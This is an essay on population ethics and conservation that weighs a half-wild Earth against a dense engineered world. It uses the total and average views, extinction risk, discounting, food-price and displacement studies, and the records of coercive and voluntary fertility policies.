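If the future could be very long, small risks to it matter a great deal. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's scenario of 10 billion people living at any time for the next 500 million years. A one-in-a-million chance of losing that future means an expected loss of 5 trillion person-years, which equals the gain from adding another 10 billion people for 500 years.

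### The speed of history

Counting everyone who ever lives also changes how much people benefit from one another's ideas. In any given year, a larger population is likely to have better technology. But Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, points out that more people also live in the years before each discovery. Suppose a cure for a disease takes 500 billion person-years to find. A population of 20 billion finds it in 25 years and one of 5 billion in 100, but both live 500 billion person-years without it. The economist Edmund Phelps wrote in 1968 that he would not halve past populations for fear of losing Mozart. On Kuruc's reasoning, halving them would probably have delayed a Mozart, but only half as many people would have lived in each year before he appeared.

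This result is exact only if twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, each person is better off in a smaller population. If people gradually lose old knowledge, each person is better off in a larger one, because more people use each idea before it disappears. With a moderate amount of duplication, Kuruc finds that the smaller population does better if 0.1 per cent of knowledge disappears each year and the larger one does better if 0.3 per cent disappears, but nobody knows the true rate. Eden and Kuruc estimate that doubling the population would raise incomes by about a fifth. People in a given year would be better off, but over the whole of history the doubling may mostly make the same things happen sooner.

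### The best path for population

In a 1969 paper, Dasgupta asked which path of population and saving is best on a total view that gives somewhat less weight to later welfare. Greaves explains the model with a farming community that can eat its rice or keep some as seed, which stands for capital. Eating less now allows a larger harvest next year.

The best population path depends on how much the harvest grows when seed and farmers both double. If the harvest always doubles too, the best population grows or shrinks forever at a constant rate. But the harvest cannot always double on a finite planet, because the land does not double. If the harvest less than doubles, the best population moves towards a constant size and stays there, so a community should grow if it starts below that size and shrink if it starts above it.

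Reaching the best population size late loses little if the future is long. Suppose the best size is 20 billion, but the world stays at 8 billion for another 200 years. Ignoring the time that growth takes, the delay loses 2.4 trillion person-years, or 1.2 per cent of the 200 trillion that a constant population of 20 billion would live in 10,000 years.

Dasgupta's model gives no figure for the best population size without facts about production and welfare. Greaves also doubts that a single stock called capital can represent both the environment and technology. People who eat too much rice one year can save more the next, but people who clear a forest may not be able to bring back the species that lived there.

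When people depend on a resource they cannot replace, giving more weight to the number of people who ever live can favor a smaller population now. Lawson and Spears, in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, proved that this can happen if the resource is limited and the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later welfare loses weight, is low enough. Suppose, for example, that farmers depend on a fixed stock of phosphate, and that later generations recycle most of theirs, so each tonne saved now supports more people later. A larger population in the first century is better off per person because it shares fixed costs, but it uses more of the stock, leaving less for later generations.

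| | Many people now | Fewer people now |
|---|---|---|
| First century | 10 billion at welfare 6 | 6 billion at welfare 5 |
| Each of the next nine centuries | 2 billion at welfare 5 | 4 billion at welfare 5 |
| Sum of each century's average welfare | 51 | 50 |
| Sum of each century's total welfare (billions) | 150 | 210 |
| The same, discounted at 1% a year (billions) | 66 | 42 |

A planner who considers only average welfare chooses many people now, while one who considers total welfare chooses fewer people now because the saved phosphate supports many more lives later. If the second planner discounts later welfare by 1 per cent a year, those later lives hardly count, and this planner also chooses many people now.

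Lawson and Spears applied their result to climate change and found that, with plausible figures, it could affect both whether a planner should want more or fewer people and by how much. Budolfson, Spears and colleagues later weakened this application when they found that billions more people would add less than a tenth of a degree of warming by 2200. Lawson and Spears's result applies better to things that people will keep using up, which may include the habitats of rare species.

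A total view also gives people more reason to protect the environment at any given population size. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues calculated the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in money terms from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, under the UN's low and high population projections. The cost in 2025 was 85 per cent higher under the high projection than the low one on a discounted total view, but only 5 per cent higher on an average view, because the total view counts every additional person harmed by warming. They found that whether slower population growth makes the world better overall also depends on which view is right.

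### Does a large population now leave less room later?

Dasgupta argues that people are running down natural capital. If so, recent economic success "may be a down payment for future failure", a phrase Cafaro quotes, and the total view could favour a smaller population now. Suppose 2 billion additional people live for a century, but the damage they do lowers the population the planet can support from 10 billion to 8 billion for the next 9,900 years. The world would gain 0.2 trillion person-years and lose nearly 20 trillion.

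Greaves contrasts this with the Danish economist Ester Boserup's account of innovation, in which shortages lead people to invent or adopt better methods. Boserup used it to explain how Europeans moved from hunting and gathering, which fed very few people, to farming that could feed cities. Greaves suggests that if they had always kept their numbers within what existing methods could support, they might still be farming as people did in 4500 BC. On this account, we should expect some damage even on the best path, so damage alone does not show that the population is too large. Greaves adds that people who ignored the damage would still risk a crash.

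The outcome depends on whether the damage outweighs the invention, and Greaves finds the argument inconclusive because nobody can measure inventions that do not exist yet. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) assumed that food production per hectare could never exceed four times its level at the time. In 1998 the economist Julian Simon reported that a commercial farm was producing 125 to 250 times that maximum per hectare. Greaves thinks the dispute between optimists and pessimists is largely a matter of temperament.

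Boserup's account is less reassuring about wild land than about food. Greaves notes that the process Boserup describes can work through prices. When farmland becomes scarce, its price rises, and farmers have a reason to use less of it. But most of nature's services are free, as Dasgupta stresses, so nobody has the same reason to use less of them as they become scarce. Invention also can't restore a species that people never knew existed.

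### Keeping a choice open

Waiting has a value of its own, called option value, when people cannot undo a decision and will know more later. The economist John Krutilla argued in 1967 that technology makes manufactured goods ever more plentiful but cannot make new natural wonders, so wild places are likely to become more valuable by comparison. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more gives even a planner who is indifferent to risk a reason to delay irreversible development.

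Suppose a government can convert a forest to farmland now or keep it. Farmland yields 60 units of welfare in each of two periods. The forest yields 40 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to yield 130, perhaps because its plants turn out to contain useful drugs, or 10. The government will find out which before the second period begins.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
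|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Keep for good | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Keep now, then decide | 40 | 95 | 135 |

Someone who compares only converting the forest now with keeping it for good will convert it. But the government can keep the forest for one period, then keep it again if it turns out to be worth 130 or farm it for 60 if it turns out to be worth 10. The second period is then worth an average of 95, halfway between 130 and 60. The total is 135, compared with 110 for keeping the forest for good, so the freedom to decide later is worth 25 units.

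Waiting is the best choice here only because the government cannot turn farmland back into the same forest. If it could do so at no cost, it would farm now, choose again later and get 155. Converting now would also be better if the chance of the high value were below about 29 per cent. Option value is therefore a strong reason to keep places whose species live nowhere else, but a weaker reason to protect a particular stretch of desert, which people could leave unprotected for decades without losing much. It supports choosing the reserves carefully more than it supports the figure of one half.

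### Which mistake is easier to undo?

Clearing too much land and having too few people are both mistakes that later generations might want to correct. Forest can grow back on abandoned farms within a century or two, but extinct species do not return. After past mass extinctions, biodiversity took millions of years to recover. A human population can recover much faster. With 2.5 children per woman, 3 billion people would become 10 billion in about two centuries.

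But people would have to want the children. Geruso and Spears looked at the 27 countries with good records where average lifetime births per woman have fallen below 1.9 for some group born since 1950. The average has not risen above 2 again in any of them. If the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Yearly births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 20 million by 2345 and below 10 million a century later. Thirty billion lives of 80 years would total 2.4 trillion person-years, about an eighth of the total for the shorter history in the opening example.

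Even a temporary decline could make the population permanently smaller. The Population Wellbeing Initiative's *New to PWI's Research?* summarises projections in which the size of any stable future population depends on when fertility starts to recover. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 19 per cent smaller than the one before, so delaying a recovery to replacement by three generations would leave the population about half as large. Geruso and Spears call decline a possible "one-way ratchet", because people may come to see whatever population size they are used to as the right one and never choose to increase it.

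The evidence for this is weaker than 27 failures to recover may suggest, because the countries share many of the same influences and the record covers only a few decades. Geruso and Spears say they are not sure that fertility will stay low, and they cite a forecast that gives a 10 per cent chance that it will be at or above replacement in 2300. They also cite simulations in which a small group with very high fertility, whose children kept its customs, would take about seven centuries to change the world's population much. Geruso and Spears doubt that the children would keep those customs. If they did, the delay would be short in a history of 10,000 years, though long for the next few generations.

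A small population is easier to recover from than extinction, though perhaps not as easy as simple growth calculations suggest. A steady population needs about two children per woman whether it numbers 5 billion or 20 billion, so the risk of endless decline does not count against Half-Earth in particular. That risk is a bigger problem for the dense engineered world, which would first need several generations of larger families. Geruso and Spears know of no policy that has brought a low-fertility country back even to replacement fertility.

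### What might end human history

If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant, humanity can expect to last one divided by that risk, so

expected person-years = population ÷ yearly risk of extinction

If the yearly risk of extinction stays at one in 1,000, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years. Kuruc cites a survey in which forecasters with good records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, while specialists in particular dangers put it at 6 per cent. If those risks continued at the same rate, humanity could expect to last nearly 8,000 years by the forecasters' estimate and about 1,300 by the specialists'. These estimates are guesses about events without precedent, but the durations they imply are close to the two in the opening example.

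Kuruc shows that the effect of population size depends on what causes the risk. The table starts with a risk of one in 10,000 for 5 billion people and gives the risk for 20 billion under three assumptions.

| Main danger | Yearly risk, 20 billion people | Expected person-years, 5 billion | Expected person-years, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural events such as asteroids | 1 in 10,000 | 50 trillion | 200 trillion |
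| Inventions or violent individuals, in proportion to numbers | 1 in 2,500 | 50 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Ecological damage, rising faster than numbers | 1 in 1,000 | 50 trillion | 20 trillion |

An asteroid would arrive on the same date however many people were alive, so a larger population would mean more lives lived before then. But a larger population would reach a dangerous invention sooner, after the same number of person-years as a smaller one. The last row reproduces the opening example, in which four times as many people face ten times the risk. The smaller population would have more lives in total only if each doubling of the population more than doubled the yearly risk, and nobody has shown that it does.

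Both groups in the survey put the risk from natural causes at 0.004 per cent by 2100, so nearly all the danger they expect comes from human activity. If that danger grows in proportion to population, every population size leads to about the same number of person-years. The best size on the total view is then the one at which lives are best, as it is on the average view. W would be better than D on both views, because its people have a welfare level of 80 instead of 30. This is the best argument for Half-Earth on the total view, but it has an important exception. New technology may also make people safer, for example by cheaply removing carbon dioxide from the air, and a larger population would develop it sooner and spend less time in danger.

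A larger population can also split the cost of defence among more people. Geruso and Spears imagine an asteroid that will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. A tax of 0.1 per cent on 10 billion people would raise more than a tax of 50 per cent on 10 million equally rich people. This is a good reason to avoid a collapse to a few million, but it gives little reason to prefer one of the two futures compared here over the other. If the defence cost a trillion dollars, 5 billion people earning $15,000 each would give up only 1.3 per cent of a year's income.

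An intact biosphere would help most after a disaster that killed most people. If 99.9 per cent died, 5 million people would survive in the smaller population and 20 million in the larger one, and either group might be enough to start again. But survivors in the dense engineered world would have lost the reactors, lamps and desalination plants that fed them, while survivors in a half-wild world would have fish, game, natural rivers and the wild relatives of crops. The dense world could prepare by storing food and seeds. Wild land would do little to prevent the dangers Kuruc describes as most likely, such as nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and future artificial intelligence, so it would mainly help with recovery and with keeping the climate stable.

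### Settlement beyond Earth

In the 1970s the American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building large rotating cylinders in space from material mined on the Moon and the asteroids. Sunlight would supply the power, rotation would simulate gravity, and the largest cylinders would each house millions of people. The population could grow far beyond what the Earth could hold, because people living in space would use none of the Earth's land and their waste heat would not warm the planet.

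Emigration alone could not relieve a crowded Earth. If a population of 10 billion grew by 1 per cent a year, about 270,000 people would have to leave every day to keep the number on Earth constant. Settlements beyond Earth would have to grow mainly through births. Ten million settlers whose numbers doubled every 50 years would pass 10 billion after five centuries. Someone who holds the total view and thinks this is achievable has much less reason to convert wild land, because the extra people could live later and elsewhere. Separate settlements would also protect humanity against disasters that affect only one planet.

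Nobody knows whether people can live in space settlements for generations. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse complex in Arizona, and the oxygen fell so low that their managers had to pump more in. Settlers would also have no wilderness beyond what they built, and their lives would have to be well above the zero level for their numbers to add much to total welfare. The possibility of space settlement is a reason to delay clearing land, but it doesn't make it safe to assume that lost ecosystems won't matter.

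### Discounting

Even a tiny discount rate can reverse the verdict on the opening example. Each figure is in trillions of discounted person-years.

| Discount rate per year | 20 billion for 1,000 years | 5 billion for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 19 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The two options are equal at a discount rate of about 0.026 per cent a year. Economists who discount welfare at 1 per cent a year would choose the larger population by four to one, because welfare after the first few centuries counts for almost nothing in their calculation. To justify this, they would have to hold that a person's suffering matters less merely because it happens later, which many philosophers reject.

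A better reason to discount is that later people may never exist. Greaves notes that a small rate can allow for extinction without treating future welfare as less important. But the opening example already includes when each population ends, so discounting for extinction would count the same risk twice. A planner should also not use the same rate for both populations if one faces a greater risk of extinction.

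*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes how the more dangerous people believe the world to be, the less reason they have to spend on benefits that arrive late, including those of a reserve. For a family line of constant size, in a model with no other reason to discount, the discount rate equals the yearly risk of human extinction. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, a benefit 100 years away counts for 90 per cent of its value, and at 1 per cent it counts for 37 per cent. The exception is spending that greatly lowers the risk. Cutting a yearly risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 adds 9,000 years to humanity's expected survival, so a reserve that made extinction less likely could be worth a great deal even in a dangerous world.

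### Uncertainty about which view is right

Someone unsure whether the total or the average view is correct could weight each by how likely it seems. Greaves and Ord have shown that this method tends to favour the total view when very many lives are at stake, even for someone who thinks that view is probably false. This happens because the total view's stakes grow with the number of people, while an average can never exceed the welfare of the best life. Many people will distrust a method whose answer depends on a theory they mostly reject.

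A more cautious method is to look for a choice that does well on several views. W does better than D on the average view if only present and future people count. W also does better on the total view if it lasts at least four times as long as D, or if extinction comes after the same number of person-years either way. D does better on the total view if the end comes at a fixed date, or if a larger population invents lasting protection sooner. Which of these conditions holds is a question of fact, so better evidence about extinction risk could change the answer even if the ethical disputes remain unsettled.

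Later generations may also understand the ethics better, which is another reason to keep their options open. If they conclude that the number of people matters most, they can still farm the wild land they inherit or settle in space, but they cannot bring back species lost to clearing if they decide that the wild land mattered more. Waiting means that fewer people live in the meantime. That loss is small over a 10,000-year future but large if humanity has only a few centuries left.

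## What each future would ask of people now living

Keeping half the land wild would leave later generations more choices, but it would burden people alive now, mainly through less farmland, higher food prices and weaker rights over land. These burdens would fall hardest on some of the poorest people in the world. The dense engineered world would require people to have more children than most of them now want, which would fall hardest on parents, especially mothers.

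### Farmland and food

Mehrabi, Ellis and Ramankutty (2018), in *The challenge of feeding the world while conserving half the planet*, estimated how much farmland Half-Earth would take at present yields. They divided the land into squares of 8 by 8 kilometres. To limit the loss of farmland, they built up the wild half first from land that governments already protect, then from other unfarmed land, and from pasture and cropland only when that ran out. The amount of farmland lost depends on whether "half" means half of the planet or half of each of its 846 ecoregions, and on whether scattered patches count.

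| Rule for choosing the wild half | Cropland lost | Pasture lost | Food calories from crops lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the planet, wherever it is cheapest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of each ecoregion, in patches among farms | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Half of each ecoregion, in large blocks | 31% | 45% | 29% |

The first rule would require giving up no farmland, because people directly use less than half of the land today. But *Toward a Half-Earth Future*, by the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, notes that much of the protected half would be desert and tundra. Under the second rule, food calories fall much less than cropland, because most of the lost harvest would have gone to animal feed, fuel and other uses. In an article for general readers, Mehrabi, Ellis and Ramankutty put the food loss at 22 per cent in India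 and 12 per cent in China, the two countries with the most undernourished people.

These figures assume that nobody responds to the loss. But prices would rise, some people would eat less, and farmers elsewhere would plant more. In 2022 Henry, Arneth and colleagues simulated these responses with two linked models in *Global and regional health and food security under strict conservation scenarios*. One model calculates how much crops can yield in each place, given its climate, water and fertiliser. The other calculates what people buy at each price, what countries trade, and which land farmers use. The researchers picked the reserves that would do most to prevent extinctions of land vertebrates, and assumed that governments gradually ended farming there until strict reserves covered 30 or 50 per cent of the land by 2040. They then compared deaths in 2060 with those in a world that created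 no new reserves.

| Cause of the change in deaths, 2060 | 30% protected | 50% protected |
|---|---|---|
| People eat less fruit and vegetables | +377,000 | +691,000 |
| More people are underweight | +87,000 | +236,000 |
| People eat less red meat | −93,000 | −297,000 |
| Fewer people are overweight | −167,000 | −448,000 |

The causes of death overlap, so the total is not the sum of the columns. Henry and colleagues estimate 31 more deaths per million people with 30 per cent protected and 28 with 50 per cent. In a population of 9 billion, that is roughly 280,000 and 250,000 deaths in the year. The larger reserve has the lower total only because higher food prices prevent more deaths from obesity and red meat, which does not help people who go hungry. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would have 196,000 of the 236,000 additional underweight deaths, while North America, Europe and Central Asia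 together would have fewer than 4,000. Total deaths in sub-Saharan Africa would fall slightly because people there could afford less meat, but food would take 18 per cent of the region's GDP instead of 12.

The reserves would slow progress against hunger without reversing it. The underweight share of South Asia's population would fall from 22 per cent in 2019 to 13 per cent in 2060 without new reserves, and to 14 per cent with half the land protected. Henry and colleagues chose a strict case, in which nobody farms inside the reserves and they are mapped without regard to who lives there. IIASA, an Austrian research institute that took part, describes the assumptions as extreme, and the researchers found the number of additional deaths surprisingly small. But they left out the income that displaced farmers would lose, and that loss could make hunger worse.

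They also left out what the reserves would do for the climate. Camargo-Alvarez, Bampoh and colleagues, in *Assessing the impact of strictly protecting 30%–50% of global land*, used the same reserves to estimate harvests and carbon storage in the late 2050s. Without new reserves, world crop production would be 13 per cent above today's. It would be 2 per cent above with 30 per cent of land protected, and 5 per cent below with 50 per cent protected. At 50 per cent, tropical harvests would fall by 30 per cent, while northern farms would produce 27 per cent more and use 50 per cent more nitrogen fertiliser. Protecting that much land would also store up to 110 billion more tonnes of carbon, about ten years of present emissions. At the usual estimate of 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, this would avoid nearly 0.2 °C. Many of the people who paid more for food would benefit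 later, though emissions from the extra fertiliser would cancel some of the gain.

### Could higher yields remove the cost?

The Breakthrough Institute argues that they could, because Half-Earth would take decades to create and yields can rise in the meantime. If reserves take 3 per cent of food calories, yields on the remaining land must rise by 3 per cent to replace them. If reserves take 29 per cent, yields must rise by 41 per cent. Farmers must meet growing demand as well, which the institute expected in 2018 to be 50 per cent higher by mid-century. Combining the two, with no new farmland, gives these figures:

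| Reserve | Rise in yields needed | Time needed at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 41 years |
| Half of each ecoregion, in patches | 55% | 44 years |
| Half of each ecoregion, in large blocks | 111% | 75 years |

Reserves in patches would set the world's farmers back about three years, and large blocks about 34. The institute is therefore right that the burden is not fixed, though large blocks would impose a small one only if governments created them slowly or yields grew much faster. Where yields grow also matters. *Reversing the great degradation of nature* describes an aid programme that raised yields by more than 50 per cent over 20 years in the African countries it targeted, while yields hardly changed where nobody made a comparable investment. Without such spending, the countries that gave up farmland would depend on imports.

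Changing diets would probably free less land by mid-century than calculations for a vegetarian world suggest. *Food systems transformation would reshape global agriculture*, published in July 2026, combines ten economic models of a world that adopts healthier diets, raises productivity and halves food waste. The median result is 6 per cent less farmland in 2050 than in 2020, with results ranging from 1 per cent more to 26 per cent less. The modelled diet still includes some meat and milk, and the population grows over the period. Livestock farmers' output would be worth 49 to 83 per cent less than the models otherwise project.

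### People who live on the land

Estimates of how many people live where the reserves would go differ widely, mostly because researchers chose the land in different ways. *Protecting half the planet could directly affect over one billion people* (Schleicher, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2019) starts with existing reserves and adds the least-used land in each ecoregion until it reaches half. *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention to safeguard biodiversity* (2022) maps important wildlife sites, intact ecosystems and enough of each species' range for the species to persist. *Social implications of the 30×30 global conservation target* (Fajardo, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to reach the 30 per cent that governments have already promised.

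| Source | Land chosen | People living there |
|---|---|---|
| Schleicher and colleagues | Half of every ecoregion, least-used land first | Just over 1 billion, 247 million of them in existing reserves |
| Schleicher and colleagues | The same, only where over 20% of natural habitat remains | 170 million outside existing reserves |
| *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention* | 44% of all land | Over 1.8 billion |
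| Fajardo and colleagues | 30%, to cover the most species and ecosystems | 2.2 billion |
| Fajardo and colleagues | 30%, to keep nature's services | 1 billion |
| Fajardo and colleagues | 30%, on Indigenous and traditional territories | 517 million |

Protecting 30 per cent of the land, chosen for its species, would affect twice as many people as protecting 50 per cent chosen for its emptiness. The land with the most species is often crowded, which complicates the advice to save species by choosing land well instead of protecting more of it. Choosing Indigenous territories would affect the fewest people, but 61 per cent of the people in the added areas live in places with a low score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

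People can live in a reserve without losing their homes. Vynne, Cajune and colleagues make this case for Half-Earth's supporters in *Preserving nature does not require human displacement*, a reply to Schleicher and colleagues. They say that they never proposed protecting half of every ecoregion or excluding people from their lands, and that their own maps leave out cities and heavily farmed regions. They have a point about cities, since Schleicher and colleagues' map of new reserves includes parts of London. But Schleicher and colleagues counted the people the plan would directly affect, and did not claim that all of them would have to move. Their figure of 170 million also excludes ecoregions with little habitat left. And if governments protect less than half of each crowded ecoregion, they must protect more than half of the others to reach 50 per cent overall, and species that live only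 in the crowded ones get less protection.

How people near a reserve fare depends on who runs it and what its rules allow. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas* (2026) finds that reserves there reduced environmental damage, but that food security and material wellbeing worsened in nearby communities. Only a small share of the reserves did well on both counts, often because local livelihoods were compatible with conservation. Henry and colleagues cite research from elsewhere showing that households were wealthier near reserves that allow several uses and attract tourists. Camargo-Alvarez and colleagues cite evidence that Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon with secure collective ownership lose less forest than other areas. Secure land rights may therefore benefit both the people and the forest.

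Compensation would be affordable. Paying each of the 170 million people $1,000 a year, close to the international poverty line of $3 a day, would cost $170 billion, or about 0.15 per cent of world output. The new money announced at the Yerevan conference is about 1 per cent of that $170 billion.

### Would Half-Earth force people into cities?

In a 2016 essay in *Aeon*, the social scientists Robert Fletcher and Bram Büscher objected that Wilson's plan would force a much smaller population into crowded cities under technocratic rule, and that it ignored the economic growth that destroys nature. Büscher and others proposed instead to regulate natural resources and redistribute them more equally.

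*Protecting Half the Planet and Transforming Human Systems Are Complementary Goals* is partly a reply to this criticism. It would require governments to design reserves with Indigenous and local communities, and would aim the bans at agribusiness, logging companies and mines, whose profits often come at poor people's expense. For the other half of the planet, it recommends shorter working weeks, less trade, and a wealth tax to pay for health care and schools in poor countries. The paper shows that Half-Earth's supporters need not want evictions, but it doesn't explain how they would stop a government from evicting people if that were a cheaper way to meet its target than negotiating.

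This programme's preference for local food grown without synthetic fertiliser also conflicts with its aim of giving up farmland. In the models by Henry and Camargo-Alvarez, northern farms use more fertiliser to make up for some of the land that the tropics give up. If tropical countries lost farmland and could import less food, food there would cost even more, unless population or meat consumption had already fallen a great deal.

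Fletcher and Büscher's charge applies at least as strongly to the dense engineered world, which needs many more people to live in cities. If that world spread over wild land, it would displace the people who live there now. Fajardo and colleagues cite an estimate that Indigenous peoples and local communities own or govern at least 32 per cent of the world's land. Neither future requires force. Villagers have been moving to cities for better jobs and schools for generations, and moving by choice is very different from being evicted, even if the same valley ends up empty.

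### Lowering the number of births

India and China have both used force to lower births. It did great harm to the people subjected to it and probably reduced births less than either government believed. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials sterilised some 8 million people in a single year, many of them under threat of losing wages, jobs or rations. Voters removed the government in 1977, and the scandal discredited family planning for years afterwards. In China, officials enforced the one-child policy with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions. Many parents aborted girls, and at the peak there were about 120 boys for every 100 girls at birth. Yet Chinese fertility had already fallen from nearly 6 children per woman in 1970 to under 3 when the policy began. An earlier campaign for later marriage and fewer births, which also involved pressure, caused part of that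 fall. But Thailand's fertility fell from about 5.6 to about 2 between 1970 and 1990 without birth limits.

Voluntary programmes have a better record. From 1977, health workers in the Matlab district of Bangladesh offered contraception at home in about half of the villages. Fertility in those villages became about 15 per cent lower than in the others, and women and children were healthier. Iran restarted its family planning programme in 1989, while more girls were staying at school. Fertility there fell from about 6.5 births per woman in the early 1980s to about 2 by 2000. An Iranian law later withdrew some benefits from fourth and subsequent children, so Iran's example is not purely voluntary.

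These programmes work because many women have more children than they want, and nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide are unintended. Their effect on population would be large but slow. *Protecting Half the Planet and Transforming Human Systems Are Complementary Goals* cites the UN's 2019 projection of 10.9 billion people in 2100, which drops to 7.3 billion if women have half a child fewer on average. Even this is far above the 2 to 4 billion its supporters want. But at about 1.6 children per woman, a population that peaked at 9 billion in the 2050s would fall to 3 billion around the 2150s or 2160s without coercion.

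Fewer births would also change who needs support. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, and fertility has long been constant.

| Children per woman | Children per 100 workers | Retired people per 100 workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 32 | 61 | 93 |
| 2.1 | 44 | 44 | 89 |
| 2.5 | 54 | 36 | 90 |

The total burden of supporting children and the old hardly differs between the two futures, but it falls on different people. Taxpayers pay for most pensions and medical care for the old, while parents do much of the work of raising children unpaid. A shrinking population would therefore need higher taxes or later retirement, and a growing one would need more unpaid work, mostly from women.

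### Raising the number of births

The dense engineered world would need roughly 2.5 children per woman for two centuries. Romania tried to raise fertility by force in 1966, when its government banned most abortions. Fertility rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year, but couples then found ways around the ban, and by the early 1980s it was back to about 2. Some 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the ban ended in 1989.

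Payments are harmless by comparison, but their effects are modest. Between 1988 and 1997 Quebec paid parents up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a third or later child. The economist Kevin Milligan estimated that the scheme raised births by 12 per cent on average and by 25 per cent among families who could get the full amount, at a cost of more than 15,000 dollars per additional birth. Some of these parents may have had the same number of children, only sooner. Hungary has spent around 5 per cent of its GDP on family support in recent years. Fertility there rose from about 1.2 children per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but was back below 1.4 by 2024. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion since 2006 trying to raise births, but its fertility still fell to 0.72 in 2023.

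Quebec's average effect would raise a country with 1.5 children per woman to about 1.7, and even the 25 per cent effect would raise it only to 1.9. Reaching 2.5 would take a rise of two-thirds. Cheaper housing, child care and more help from fathers might do more than cash, because many people in rich countries have fewer children than they would like. But in European surveys the average ideal is only a little over two children, so if every couple had the family they wanted, the population would be roughly steady.

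### Is anyone wronged by not being born?

A woman whom officials sterilise against her will has a complaint against them, but the child she would have had does not, because that child never exists. Accepting this does not require a person-affecting view, since someone can hold the total view and still deny that couples who have no children wrong anybody. If nobody has a right to be born, nobody can defend forced pregnancy as a way to respect that right.

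Some supporters of the total view would argue that billions of good lives could outweigh violations of the rights of a few million people. Even if they are right, it is doubtful that coercion would produce those lives, since Romania's abortion ban raised births only briefly.

The argument is weaker in reverse, because a child can have a complaint about being born if its life is bad enough. In World D, 40 billion people have an average welfare of 30. Answers to the ladder question today often have a standard deviation of about two steps, or 25 units. If welfare varied by that much and followed a bell curve, more than 4 billion people in D would have lives worse than nothing, compared with a few million in the half-wild World W, where the average is 80. The averages already include this suffering, but anyone who thinks that creating a miserable life is a wrong that good lives elsewhere cannot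 cancel has a further reason to avoid D.

### Which means are permissible

Forced sterilisation, forced abortion and bans on contraception are wrong whether they aim for a smaller or a larger population, and so is evicting people from land they have a claim to. Fines for a third child are less cruel, but they also hurt the child, and they hurt poor families most. An economist could still defend such fines if an additional child clearly harmed other people overall, or payments for larger families if the child clearly benefited them. Nobody knows which is true. Dasgupta thinks other people lose more from an additional person's damage to nature than they gain from that person, while Eden and Kuruc estimate that they gain more from the person's ideas than they lose. That is too little agreement to justify punishing anyone for having a child or for not having one.

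Governments may offer contraception, schooling, child care and money, and they may try to persuade. All but persuasion mostly help people have the number of children they already want, so they could move fertility between perhaps 1.5 and a little over 2 children per woman. Fertility in that range could keep the population steady or reduce it to a few billion over a century or two, and Half-Earth is compatible with either.

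The permissible ways to protect land are purchase, compensation, and reserves that residents help to design and run. Governments could probably protect 30 per cent this way if they relied heavily on sparsely populated places and Indigenous territories whose owners agreed. Protecting half would require the consent of far more people, perhaps the 170 million in Schleicher and colleagues' narrower estimate. It would also require food aid or cash for poor households in South Asia and Africa while yields caught up. Some communities would refuse, and reserves would then have to cover less than half the land or expand in places with fewer species.

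There is no comparable route to the dense engineered world. People may choose to live in towers and eat food grown under lamps, and governments may build the reactors, but population growth on that scale would depend on successive generations of parents wanting larger families than most people in rich countries now say they want.

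## Value in wild nature beyond human welfare

Some people reject the question of which future better serves human welfare because it assumes that forests, tigers and beetles matter only for what they do for people. Philosophers call that assumption anthropocentrism. Its critics hold that other living things also have intrinsic value, meaning value apart from their usefulness to anyone. Lynn, who supports Half-Earth, found the assumption in Wilson's earlier thinking. In a talk in the early 2000s, Wilson seemed resigned to losing much of the world's wildlife and proposed a survey to sample and store it so that medicine could still use its genes. Such a store would make up for part of the loss if only human welfare counts, but for almost none of it if the species matter in themselves.

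Routley and Routley argue in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that a definition cannot limit morality to human interests, because people already understand words such as "moral" and "value", and ordinary usage does not restrict them in this way. Someone who calls it wrong to torture a dog is not misusing the word "wrong". It still makes sense to ask which future is better for people, but the answer settles what people should do only if nothing else matters.

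### The last man

The best-known argument that something else does matter comes from a 1973 paper by the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, reconstructs it, and the steps are roughly these:

1. Western ethics rests on a "freedom principle": people may do as they wish if they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably.
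2. One man has survived the collapse of the world, and nobody will come after him. He sets about killing every animal and plant he can, painlessly.
3. He harms no other person and does not harm himself, so the freedom principle permits what he does.
4. What he does is wrong.
5. The freedom principle is therefore false, and people need a new ethic that does not contain it.

Lamb points out that this argument establishes little about the new ethic, since it doesn't show that trees have rights, or even that living things have intrinsic value. Routley briefly considered a smaller repair, which would forbid acts that would harm other people if they were there. The idea was also not entirely new to Western ethics. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore, disagreeing with Sidgwick, argued that a beautiful world is better than a heap of filth even if nobody can ever see either. Moore later gave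 up this view.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Altshuler reports in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature* that many students do not share the intuition. Those who do may be unable to picture the scene without thinking of future generations, or may be reacting as they would to someone defacing Picasso's *Guernica*. People who think that even a painless death harms a deer can also condemn the man for that alone, so a clearer test of value in nature would have him destroy only plants.

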